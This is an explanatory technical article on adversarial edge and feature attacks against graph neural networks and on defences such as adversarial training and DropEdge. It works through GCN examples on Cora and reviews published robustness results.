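# Training graph neural networks with feature noise and dropped edges to resist attacks

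## Graph neural networks and the attacks made on them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite other papers, accounts that pay other accounts, or atoms that share bonds. To classify an item, a GNN combines the item's data with its neighbours' data, and repeats this several times so that information travels along the links. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve areas where people use GNNs, including drug discovery and fraud detection.

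The reliance on neighbours also makes GNNs easy to mislead. An attacker can cause a wrong answer about one account without changing that account, by altering another account or adding a link between the two. Researchers have known since 2018 that a handful of such changes can be enough. One family of defences alters the graph during training. Some of these methods make random changes, while others search for the change that most harms the current model and train on it.

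### A citation network as data

Most experiments in this field use citation networks, and Cora is the usual first choice. Each node in Cora is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per paper, with $A_{ij}=1$ if either of papers $i$ and $j$ cites the other and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per paper and one column per dictionary word, with a 1 where the paper contains the word. The label $y_i$ is the class of paper $i$. A model is given the labels of a few papers and has to predict the rest, a task called node classification.

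*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses 20 labelled papers per class for training and 1,000 papers for testing, a pattern that later work mostly follows. The first three rows below give its counts, and the last three come from *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Classes | Features per node | Nodes | Edges |
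|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 1,433 | 2,708 | 5,429 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 3,703 | 3,327 | 4,732 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 500 | 19,717 | 44,338 |
| Chameleon | 5 | 3,132 | 2,277 | 36,101 |
| Squirrel | 5 | 3,148 | 5,201 | 217,073 |
| OGB-arXiv | 40 | 128 | 169,343 | 1,166,243 |

In Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, linked papers tend to share a class. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilic, meaning that linked nodes often differ in class, and attacks and defences can rank quite differently on them than on the other three datasets.

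Papers that name the same dataset can use different versions of its graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, kept only the largest connected component of Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes, and used a variant of Cora called Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. They also treated Cora-ML's features as binary, while Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, treat them as continuous. This difference matters for any method that adds noise to features, because only continuous features can change by small amounts such as 0.1.

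### The GCN layer, worked through on four papers

The standard simple GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. One layer computes

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W).$$

Here $H$ holds one row of numbers per node going into the layer, and $H'$ holds the rows coming out. In the first layer $H$ is just $X$. $W$ is a matrix of weights that the model learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $\hat{A}$ does the mixing between neighbours. To build it, add a link from every node to itself, $\tilde{A} = A + I$ (with $I$ the identity matrix), count each node's links including that new one, $\tilde{d}_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$, and set

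$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}}.$$

The graph alone determines $\hat{A}$, which stays fixed during training. The usual model stacks two such layers and ends with a softmax, which turns each node's scores into class probabilities. In 2016 this model reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora, against 55.1% for a version without the neighbour mixing. So a large part of the information a GCN uses to classify a paper comes from the graph, which an outsider may be able to edit.

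A graph of four papers is enough to show the mechanism. Paper 2 has citation links to papers 1, 3 and 4, and there are no other links. The dictionary has two words, "neuron" and "theorem", and the classes are neural networks (N) and theory (T). Paper 1 contains both words, papers 2 and 3 only "neuron", and paper 4 only "theorem". Take a single layer with $W = I$, so that the first score counts for N and the second for T, and the larger one wins. (ReLU changes nothing here, since no score is negative.)

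Paper 1 has $\tilde{d}_1 = 2$ and paper 2 has $\tilde{d}_2 = 4$. Paper 1 therefore gives weight $1/2$ to itself and $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.354$ to paper 2:

$$0.5\,(1,1) + 0.354\,(1,0) = (0.854,\ 0.500).$$

The model predicts N. The paper's own words are evenly balanced, and its neighbour decides the matter.

Adding one edge between papers 1 and 4 gives both $\tilde{d} = 3$. The weights for paper 1 are then $1/3$ on itself, $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.289$ on paper 2 and $1/3$ on paper 4. Its scores become $(0.622, 0.667)$ and its prediction flips to T. With the original edges, changing the word in paper 2 from "neuron" to "theorem" also flips the prediction for paper 1, even though paper 1 and its links are unchanged.

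| Paper | Original graph | Edge 1–4 added | Paper 2's word swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.854, 0.500) N | (0.622, 0.667) **T** | (0.500, 0.854) **T** |
| 2 | (0.957, 0.707) N | (0.892, 0.577) N | (0.707, 0.957) **T** |
| 3 | (0.854, 0.000) N | (0.854, 0.000) N | (0.500, 0.354) N |
| 4 | (0.354, 0.500) T | (0.622, 0.667) T | (0.000, 0.854) T |

Paper 2's scores change in the middle column even though the new edge does not touch it, because the edge changes the degrees of paper 2's neighbours, and the weights depend on those degrees. With a second layer, changes affect papers farther away. Mafi and colleagues show that, ignoring the nonlinearity, a feature change $\Delta X$ shifts the output of an $L$-layer GCN by $\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W$, where $W$ is now the product of all the layers' weights. In the toy graph with $L=2$, a change to paper 3 reaches paper 1 through paper 2 with weight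 $1/8$.

The example favours the attacker, because paper 1 is close to the boundary and has only one neighbour. A node with many neighbours of its own class is harder to move across it.

### Kinds of attack

Zügner and colleagues were the first to study attacks on graphs with node features, and they introduced much of the vocabulary. A structure attack changes $A$ and a feature attack changes $X$. The target is the node the attacker wants misclassified, and the attacker nodes are those the attacker can edit. In an influencer attack, the target is not one of the attacker nodes, as when paper 2's word changed paper 1's class. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, add a further option, which is to inject new nodes.

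Jin and colleagues put timing and aim into a single formula. In slightly adapted notation, the attacker looks for an altered graph $(A',X')$ that solves

$$\max_{(A',X')\in\mathcal{B}}\ \sum_{u\in V_t} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X')_u,\ y_u\big).$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the perturbation set, all the altered graphs within the attacker's reach, which usually means within some budget of changes. $f_{\theta^*}$ is the trained model with weights $\theta^*$, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction for node $u$ gets worse. If $\theta^*$ comes from training on the clean graph, the attack is an evasion attack: the model is finished and the attacker edits what it reads. If $\theta^*$ comes from training on the altered graph, it is a poisoning attack. In a targeted attack $V_t$ is a small set of chosen nodes, whereas in a global attack it is the whole test set. (Many papers write "untargeted"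 for global. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, call their own attack non-targeted while aiming at one node at a time, apparently because any wrong class will do.)

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has everything, including the model's weights, and can use its gradients. A gray-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the weights, and typically trains a substitute model and hopes that what fools it will also fool the original. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor training labels and can only query the model. Dai and colleagues divide black-box attacks further by whether the model returns confidence scores or only a class, and whether the attacker may query the samples under attack.

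Nettack, an early attack algorithm by Zügner and colleagues, cut the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly on Cora-ML from 90% to 1%. They allowed as many changes as the target had neighbours, plus two, and retrained the GCN after each attack. When Nettack could edit only five neighbours of the target, the GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly.

In 2026, Ngo and colleagues reran seven attacks under a common protocol and got less lopsided results. They selected 50 correctly classified nodes per run, including the ten with the highest degrees, a group that Nettack's usual selection tends to miss. With a budget of one edge on Cora, the six optimised attacks still made a GCN misclassify 26–32% of these nodes by evasion and 29–33% by poisoning. A naive baseline, which picks edges from degrees and features without using a model, managed 13% and 15%. High-degree nodes were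 misclassified far less often, at rates between 5% and 28% across the undefended models and attacks. These figures don't contradict the ones from 2018, since both the budget and the targets differ, but they are a better guide to what one edge can do.

### Transductive and inductive learning

Cora is a single fixed graph, so models are usually trained on it in the transductive setting, where the training data includes the test papers' words and citations but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes arrive after training, as when new customers join a payment network.

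Zügner and colleagues argued that poisoning is the natural threat in the transductive setting. The model trains on the same graph that it will label, so whoever edits that graph edits the training data. Many later papers on defence nonetheless tested evasion attacks there, and Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found a hole in that test. Take any trained GNN $f$ and give it a stored copy of the clean training graph. Whatever graph $(A',X')$ arrives later, the new model $\tilde{f}$ discards it and reads the copy:

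$$\tilde{f}(A',X') = f(A,X).$$

Evasion attacks cannot hurt this model because it predicts from a stored copy of the clean graph. Its robust accuracy, the share of nodes it still classifies correctly under attack, therefore equals its clean accuracy, even though it has not learned to resist changes. Gosch and colleagues prove that if $f$ has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, this method is an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem in the transductive setting. It fails when new nodes appear at test time, because the stored copy does not contain them. The concern for practical models is that a flexible enough GNN can move towards the same solution during training, and a transductive evasion test would then overstate its robustness.

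### Three training objectives

The total loss over the labelled nodes $V_L$ is $L(\theta; A, X) = \sum_{i\in V_L} \ell(f_\theta(A,X)_i,\, y_i)$. Ordinary training and the two kinds of training on altered graphs differ only in the operators they apply to $L$.

| Training | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\min_\theta\ L(\theta; A, X)$ |
| Random perturbation | $\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(A',X')\sim q}\ L(\theta; A', X')$ |
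| Adversarial | $\min_\theta\ \max_{(A',X')\in\mathcal{B}}\ L(\theta; A', X')$ |

In random perturbation training, $q$ is a rule for making random changes, such as "delete each edge with probability 0.1" or "add a little noise to every feature", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its outcomes. In practice the program draws a fresh altered graph at each pass and trains on it. Adversarial training replaces the average with the worst case over the perturbation set. Finding that worst case is itself an attack problem, so Gosch and colleagues approximate it by attacking the current model anew in every training iteration. Mafi and colleagues point out the price for feature attacks: an inner search of $k$ gradient steps multiplies the cost of each training step by about $k$. (They write their objective with an expectation outside the maximum. That average runs over the data, not over the perturbations,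 so it is still adversarial training.)

The four-paper example shows how much the original, average and worst-case losses can differ. Suppose paper 1 is the only labelled node, its true class is N, and exactly one edge can change. Three edges can be deleted and three can be inserted, giving six possible changes. With the weights above, paper 1's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to N) is 0.532 on the original graph. The average over the six changes is only slightly higher, at 0.565, but the worst change, inserting edge 1–4, raises the loss to 0.716. If the random rule only deletes edges, the average is 0.571, and training never includes the insertion that flips the prediction.

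The literature does not consistently distinguish random perturbation training from adversarial training. Dai and colleagues dropped random edges during training and described this as a form of adversarial training that takes little computation. Jin and colleagues' survey also classifies the method as adversarial training, next to a min-max problem that the method does not solve. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives separate formulas for random and adversarial perturbations, but its review of earlier work still describes random edge dropping as something done "in adversarial training". When a paper reports that adversarial training helped, readers can check whether the method searches for perturbations that harm the current model, by gradients or otherwise, since a method without such a search is random perturbation training.

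## Stating which attacks the model should withstand

To train on altered graphs, the defender has to choose either the rule $q$ for random changes or the perturbation set $\mathcal{B}$ for adversarial ones, because the data determine neither. So the first step is to write down which attacks the model should withstand. The main objection to these methods is that the model may then withstand little else.

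### Five kinds of prior knowledge

"Prior knowledge of the attack" can mean knowing what the attacker alters, how much they alter, or which algorithm they use. It can also mean having a clean graph to train on, or knowing which properties clean graphs have. A defence can depend on only some of these.

An attacker can alter features or edges, or inject new nodes. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) assumes an attacker who can reach only a few nodes, and none of the most prominent ones, such as celebrities in a social network. Most defences consider only edges. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) examined seven defences, only one of which also discussed changes to features. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still describes feature attacks as a significant gap in the literature.

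The budget limits how much the attacker may alter. Ngo and colleagues use a single budget for features and edges:

$$\sum_{u,v} |X_{uv}-X'_{uv}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

In the four-paper example, adding edge 1–4 counts as one change, while replacing "neuron" with "theorem" in paper 2 counts as two, because one word is removed and another is added. The formula therefore gives adding or removing a word the same weight as adding or removing a citation, but a real attacker may find one much harder than the other.

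The attack algorithm is separate from the set of perturbations it searches. Two attackers with the same budget can pick quite different edges, and a defence that stops one may fail against the other. Adversarial training only approximates the worst case, so a defender can choose the right perturbation set and still train against an algorithm that searches it poorly.

Defences against evasion usually assume a clean training graph. Under poisoning, the attacker has already edited that graph, so adversarial training would build its perturbation set around the edited version. In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) switched methods for poisoning and took provisional labels from a model that ignores edges, because they had no clean graph on which to train an accurate GNN. Defenders may also assume that the validation set, the labelled nodes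 used to tune the model's settings, is clean. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026), which deals with attackers who falsify labels, treats this assumption as unrealistic. Ngo and colleagues tune all their models on clean data.

Some defences rely on a property of clean graphs. Jaccard-GCN relies on homophily, meaning that linked nodes are alike, so it deletes every edge between nodes whose features overlap too little and then runs an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. SVD-GCN relies on low rank, meaning that a few broad patterns of linking reproduce most of the adjacency matrix, so it replaces the matrix with an approximation built from those patterns.

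### The objection and the replies to it

*Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that most defences depend heavily on priors about clean graphs or attack strategies, such as homophily and low rank, and that these priors are often heuristic. A defence based on homophily cannot measure the similarity of nodes that have no features, and one based on low rank may discard real information along with the attack. Applied to training on altered graphs, the objection is that the model learns to resist the changes it saw in training, so an attacker who makes other changes faces something close to an undefended GNN.

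Ngo and colleagues wrote almost the opposite in 2026: defences "generally operate without any prior knowledge of specific attacks".

Most of this conflict comes from two meanings of "prior". Ngo and colleagues mean priors about the attack algorithm. In their benchmark neither side knows the other's model or strategy, so a defender can't prepare specifically for Nettack. Luo and colleagues mainly mean priors about the properties of clean graphs. Jaccard-GCN fits both descriptions because it doesn't refer to any attack but is useless if linked nodes are not alike.

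Some of the conflict remains, though, because researchers often find these properties by studying particular attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a common recipe in which researchers look at the edges that one attack inserts (often Nettack), find a property that separates them from clean edges, and filter on it. Jaccard-GCN's designers noticed that earlier attacks tend to link dissimilar nodes, and SVD-GCN's designers noticed that Nettack's changes fall disproportionately in the part of the matrix that a low-rank approximation removes. Both designs drew on knowledge of specific attacks, even if neither requires knowing at test time which attack is being used. An attacker who knows the filter can choose edges that pass it, so Luo and colleagues have the better argument on this point.

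Li and colleagues take a third position. They agree that defences built on a property of clean graphs are fragile, but write that adversarial training "does not rely on any prior knowledge of the adversary". This holds for properties of clean graphs, which the min-max objective does not use, but the defender still has to supply the type of change, the budget and the search algorithm. Neither of Luo and colleagues' two examples concerns adversarial training, so the case against it has to rest on the perturbation set.

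The five kinds of knowledge also help with methods that their designers present as free of priors. Luo and colleagues' own method, which repairs an attacked graph using a generative model of clean ones, covers only edge changes made after training. It also detects tampering using a statistic that should be higher for attacked nodes. Li and colleagues train detectors to recognise malicious edges, using examples generated by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient-based attack.

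| Defence | Changes it addresses | Limit on their number | Attack algorithm | Clean training graph | Property it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on edges | Insertions and deletions | Budget | Gradient-based search | Yes | None |
| Jaccard-GCN | Insertions | None | None, but earlier attacks inspired it | No | Linked nodes have similar features |
| Luo and colleagues | Insertions and deletions | None | None | Yes | Attacked nodes stand out statistically |
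| Li and colleagues (evasion) | Insertions | Budget of the PGD attack | PGD | Yes | Malicious edges differ from clean ones |

Jaccard-GCN and Li and colleagues' defence address only insertions because they only remove edges, and so cannot restore a deleted one.

### Random noise is an assumption too

Random noise has no target, so it can look like a way around the problem. But the rule $q$ decides which altered graphs the model trains on, and how often. DropEdge is a clear case. As *Beyond Homophily* (2026) writes it out for a privacy defence, each existing edge disappears independently with probability $p$. If the graph has $m$ edges and the altered version has $m'$, then

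$$q(A'\mid A) = \begin{cases} p^{\,m-m'}(1-p)^{m'} & \text{if every edge of } A' \text{ is in } A,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Any graph with an inserted edge has probability zero, and insertions are what many attacks favour.

Random deletions also differ from an attacker's because they are spread over the whole graph. On Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges, each draw with $p=0.05$ deletes about 399 edges, and rarely fewer than 340 or more than 460. A node with two neighbours loses both in one draw out of 400, and a node with five loses all of them in about one draw out of three million. An attacker can isolate the node with five neighbours by deleting five edges.

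If random insertions are allowed, their probability relative to deletions must also be chosen, because real graphs are sparse. Cora-ML has almost 500 unlinked pairs of nodes for every linked pair, so flipping all pairs with equal probability would almost always insert edges. When Gosch and colleagues computed guarantees for their models, they set the probability of deletion to 0.6 and of insertion to 0.01. On a graph the size of Cora-ML, even those settings would delete about 4,800 edges and insert about 39,000.

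Feature noise can move a node as far as an attack does but spread the change differently across its features. Suppose a defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of the 1,433 word entries of a paper in Cora. The noisy paper is about $0.1\sqrt{1433}\approx 3.8$ from the original, roughly as far as flipping 14 words would move it. Yet a single entry hardly ever changes by even 0.5, so training almost never includes anything like a flipped word. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, raised a related problem with defences from image recognition. Those often assume that no input changes by more than some $\epsilon$ below 0.1, and with binary features any $\epsilon$ below 1 permits no change at all.

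### Global and local budgets

Zügner and Günnemann's solution was to count changed entries, with two limits. The attacker may change at most $Q$ entries among all the nodes that can influence the target, and at most $q$ entries at any one node (this $q$ is a number, unrelated to the rule above):

$$\mathcal{X}_{q,Q} = \{X' \text{ binary}:\ \|X'-X\|_0 \le Q,\ \ \|X'_n-X_n\|_0 \le q \text{ for every node } n\}.$$

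The symbol $\|\cdot\|_0$ stands for the number of nonzero entries. $Q$ is a global budget and $q$ is a local one. For example, with $Q=10$ and $q=2$, an attacker must target at least five nodes to use the whole global budget.

For edges, work on adversarial training before 2023 used only the global limit, usually set as a percentage of all edges. Gosch and colleagues report that on Cora-ML, a limit of 5% allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. Replacing every link of an average node takes about 11 changes, counting deletions and insertions, so 798 changes are enough to replace all the neighbours of 70 average nodes, or of nearly 200 nodes with two neighbours each. They also report that most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours.

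The figure of 798 seems to come from counting every edge twice. Five percent of 7,981 undirected edges is 399, but the adjacency matrix records each edge in both directions. It therefore has 15,962 nonzero entries, and 5% of those is 798. Mujkanovic and colleagues allow for this by writing a budget of $\Delta$ edges as $\|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) count each edge once, and get 263 changes for 5% of a version of Cora with 5,278 edges. The problem with the global budget remains after halving the number, because 399 changes are still enough to replace all the neighbours of 35 nodes of average degree.

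It does matter for comparing results. In their experiments Gosch and colleagues use yet another base, the edges of the targeted nodes only:

$$\Delta = \Big\lfloor \epsilon \sum_{u\in V_t} d_u/2 \Big\rfloor,$$

where $d_u$ is the number of neighbours of node $u$. If the targets are a tenth of Cora-ML's nodes, $\epsilon=5\%$ allows only about 40 changes. A robust accuracy "at 5%" can thus refer to 40, 399 or 798 changed edges on the same graph.

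Attackers use the freedom that a global budget gives them. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%, and report that most of the nodes whose predictions they flipped had received more changes than they had neighbours. Training against such an attacker can also leave little reason to use a GNN. On a small social network, a flexible GNN trained with only a global budget became very robust to edge changes by learning to ignore the links almost entirely.

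To fix this, they added a local budget that limits the edge changes at each node to half its number of neighbours, rounded down (a quarter on the much larger OGB-arXiv graph), and they built an attack called LR-BCD that respects both limits. Each edge change counts against the budgets of both nodes it involves. In the four-paper graph, paper 2 has three neighbours and a budget of one, while the other papers have one neighbour each and a budget of zero. All six possible insertions and deletions involve at least one of those three papers, so none is allowed, including adding edge 1–4, which flipped paper 1.

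That restriction excludes any forged link to a node with a single neighbour. Such nodes are among the easiest to flip, and a new account in a payment network may well be one. A defender worried about forged links to new accounts should set a minimum local budget of one or two and accept lower robust accuracy.

Another idea was to require that the altered graph keep roughly the same degree distribution, so that the attack is hard to notice. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges can rewire an entire graph without changing that distribution. Mujkanovic and colleagues leave the constraint out of their tests, partly because it barely hindered attacks in earlier experiments.

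### When a change alters the true class

Attack budgets are small so that the altered node should still belong to its original class. A person can check this for an image by looking at it, but not for a node in a large graph. If enough of a node's links change, its correct class may change too.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues studied this on synthetic graphs generated by known rules. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not, which matches the mix of links in Cora. Features are random numbers whose average depends on the class. The researchers use these rules to compute the best possible classifier, $g$, which serves as the standard of truth. For a model $f$ that agrees with $g$ on the clean graph, an altered graph is adversarial if it changes $f$'s prediction but not $g$'s. If it changes $g$'s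 prediction but not $f$'s, the model is over-robust, meaning that it keeps a prediction the data no longer support.

They then linked new nodes to nodes of the other class and counted how often the output of $g$ changed. The columns below differ in how informative the features are, measured by the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only features.

| Edges added to the node | Features alone: 68% | 83% | 93% | 99% |
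|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as it has neighbours | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Its number of neighbours plus two | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row is the budget used for Nettack in its first tests in 2018. Where features are weak, this budget can change the correct answer for nearly every node. The percentages don't transfer directly to Cora, which has seven classes and real text, but they support a local budget well below a node's number of neighbours. They also show that no fixed count is safe for all nodes, since changing one edge is sometimes enough to change the correct answer.

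Over-robustness can inflate a model's measured robustness. In one test, a GCN was attacked on synthetic graphs where features alone give 59% accuracy, with a budget equal to the node's number of neighbours. Under a deliberately weak attack, 30.3% of its measured robustness lay beyond the point where the right answer had changed, compared with 11.4% under Nettack. A model that ignores edges gets the highest possible robustness score on this kind of test. The evidence on real graphs is indirect, because nobody has the perfect classifier $g$ for them. On Cora-ML, the median node with one neighbour kept its prediction through more than ten edge changes, which makes over-robustness likely but doesn't prove it. On the synthetic graphs, the models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the measure allowed for changed classes.

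The problem is more direct in adversarial training, because the model is trained to predict the original label on every altered graph. Li and colleagues argue that if the altered neighbourhood actually indicates another class, the model learns a wrong association between neighbourhoods and labels. They say this is why adversarial training had done poorly on edges when transferred directly from images.

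How much over-robustness matters depends on what the labels mean. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues define a node's true class as the most likely one given the data, under the process that generates clean graphs. But a forged citation does not change what a paper is about, and a fraudster who acquires links to honest accounts is still a fraudster. In such cases the original label stays correct however many links change, so the defender wants some of what their measure counts as over-robustness. If the links partly determine the class, as in community membership, a model that never changes its answer will be wrong when changed links change the class. The defender has to decide which case applies before choosing a budget, and cannot tell from the graph alone.

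## Training with randomly dropped edges

DropEdge randomly deletes a share of the edges in every training epoch (one pass over the training data) and gives the model the full graph at test time. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *DropEdge* to help train deep networks, not to resist attacks. Dai and colleagues had tried the same operation a year earlier as a defence that needs little computation, and it gained about one percentage point against an attacker who could only delete edges. Most attacks rely on adding edges, and the case for random dropping is weaker against them.

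### The procedure

For a GCN and a dropping rate $p$, the steps are:

1. Go through the undirected edges once and delete each with probability $p$, clearing both of its entries, $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$.
2. Add the self-links, count the degrees again and compute a new $\hat{A}$ from the surviving edges.
3. Run the model on the thinned graph, compute the loss on the labelled nodes and update the weights.
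4. Return to the full graph and start the next epoch with a fresh draw.
5. After training, predict with the $\hat{A}$ of the full graph.

The second step is easy to overlook. In the four-paper graph, deleting the edge between papers 2 and 3 lowers paper 2's count from 4 to 3, so the weight that paper 1 gives to paper 2 rises from 0.354 to $1/\sqrt{6}\approx 0.408$. A program that only set entries of the old $\hat{A}$ to zero would leave that weight at 0.354.

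Even with the right normalisation, the training graphs differ systematically from the test graph. At $p=0.5$, the average weights over the possible draws in paper 1's update are 0.209 for paper 2 and 0.75 for paper 1 itself. On the full graph, they are 0.354 and 0.5. The model therefore trains on graphs in which a paper's own words count for more than they will at test time.

### What DropEdge was for, and how it held up

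Rong and colleagues wanted to reduce over-fitting and over-smoothing in deep GCNs. Over-fitting occurs when the model learns accidental patterns in a small training set. Over-smoothing occurs when many rounds of neighbour averaging leave the output with little connection to the input features. Deleting random edges gives the model a different graph in each epoch and reduces the mixing of features between neighbours.

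Early comparisons favoured DropEdge. On clean graphs, *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks via Dropping Graph Connections* (Chen, Li and Wu) reports 82.8% on Cora and 72.3% on Citeseer for DropEdge, against 81.5% and 70.3% for a plain GCN. Later work with better-tuned baselines found much less benefit. *Aggregation Buffer* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2025) searched extensively for good GCN settings on twelve datasets, and DropEdge then scored below the plain GCN on ten of them. Most of the differences were under half a point, but on Squirrel DropEdge was 3.3 points worse. *RADE* (Saber and Salehi-Abari, 2026) switched off all other regularisation and found small gains on five of eight datasets, none above 0.31 points. Both papers used two-layer networks, so their results are weak evidence about the deep networks DropEdge was meant for.

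Lee and colleagues also offer an explanation, and it bears on robustness. Write $Q(y\mid G)$ for the model's class probabilities on the full graph, $Q(y\mid\tilde{G})$ for those on a thinned one, and $P$ for the true probabilities. The loss under DropEdge splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,Q(y\mid G)\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log Q(y\mid G)-\log Q(y\mid\tilde{G})\big].$$

The first part measures how far the model's predictions on the full graph are from the truth, and the second measures how much they worsen when edges are removed. On Pubmed, DropEdge reduced the second part but increased the first by about as much, even with a carefully tuned drop rate.

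They trace this trade-off to neighbour averaging. In a network that ignores edges, two inputs with identical representations at one layer stay identical at every later layer. In a GCN, the next layer multiplies them by two different matrices, $\hat{A}_1$ and $\hat{A}_2$, which makes them differ again. The bound Lee and colleagues prove on the difference after a layer includes the term $C_1|V|\,\|\hat{A}_1-\hat{A}_2\|$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $C_1$ grows with the layer's weights. Training can reduce this term only by shrinking the weights, which presumably weakens the useful signal too.

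Their remedy is to freeze a trained GCN, add a small correcting block to each layer, and use DropEdge to train only those blocks. This raised accuracy on all twelve datasets, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. They measured robustness by accuracy on groups such as nodes with few neighbours and did not test the model against attacks.

### Edge dropping as a defence in 2018

Dai and colleagues reasoned that training on attacked graphs should help, and looked for a substitute that takes less computation. They dropped edges at random across the whole graph in each training step. They don't state the drop rate.

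After training, the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target node, chosen by one of four methods. RandSampling picks at random, GradArgmax uses the model's gradients, GeneticAlg evolves candidate deletions using the model's confidence scores, and RL-S2V is a reinforcement-learning attacker that needs only the predicted classes. The attacked model was a GCN, tested on three citation networks and on Finance, a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards in which the task is to spot abnormal transactions. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent without and then with edge dropping.

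| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 → 71.3 | 81.0 → 81.7 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 88.67 → 88.55 |
| RandSampling | 67.6 → 67.7 | 78.5 → 79.2 | 79.0 → 78.2 | 87.44 → 87.44 |
| GradArgmax | 63.0 → 63.9 | 71.3 → 72.5 | 72.4 → 72.4 | 86.33 → 87.32 |
| GeneticAlg | 63.7 → 64.6 | 71.2 → 72.6 | 72.3 → 72.5 | 85.96 → 86.45 |
| RL-S2V | 62.7 → 63.9 | 71.2 → 72.8 | 72.8 → 72.9 | 85.43 → 85.80 |

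Dai and colleagues summarise this as a fall of about 1% in the attack rate and call the improvement not significant in scale. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy without any attack. Under RL-S2V on Cora, accuracy under attack rises by 1.6 points, but accuracy without an attack also rises by 0.7, so the damage done by the attack shrinks by only 0.9. Averaged over the three optimised attacks and four datasets, the damage shrinks by 0.8 points, which on the citation networks is about eight of 1,000 test papers. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs.

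These conditions also favoured the defence. The attacker could only delete edges, which is exactly what the training imitates, and could delete only one. The test used transductive evasion, where a model can look robust by memorising the clean graph. In 2025, Yang and colleagues still described the benefit of random edge dropping as slight.

### Attacks mostly add edges

Dai and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a criminal who looks creditworthy after connecting to other people on Facebook or LinkedIn. That attacker adds edges, but the attackers in their citation and finance experiments only delete them.

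Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, looked at which changes attacks make. They compared linked papers by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that occur in either. After a gradient-based attack on Cora-ML, the targets had many more neighbours with low similarity. In a typical example, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours by removing its link to a paper with similarity 0.113 and adding links to two papers that shared no words with it. Wu and colleagues found that the attacks they examined favoured adding edges over removing them, and that the most powerful change was to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels.

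The GCN layer suggests why adding an edge tends to do more harm than deleting one. A new neighbour contributes its whole row of features, while a node that loses a neighbour often still has others of the same class. In *ADEdgeDrop*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) added or removed 5–40% of edges at random and also found that additions generally did more harm, probably because longer paths can substitute for a missing edge.

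Wu and colleagues analyzed similarity in a citation network, where linked papers tend to be alike. On heterophilic graphs such as Squirrel, genuine edges also join unlike nodes, so the pattern they found may not hold there. Bahi cautions that a real attacker may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges. If the attacker can only remove edges, random dropping at least imitates that kind of change.

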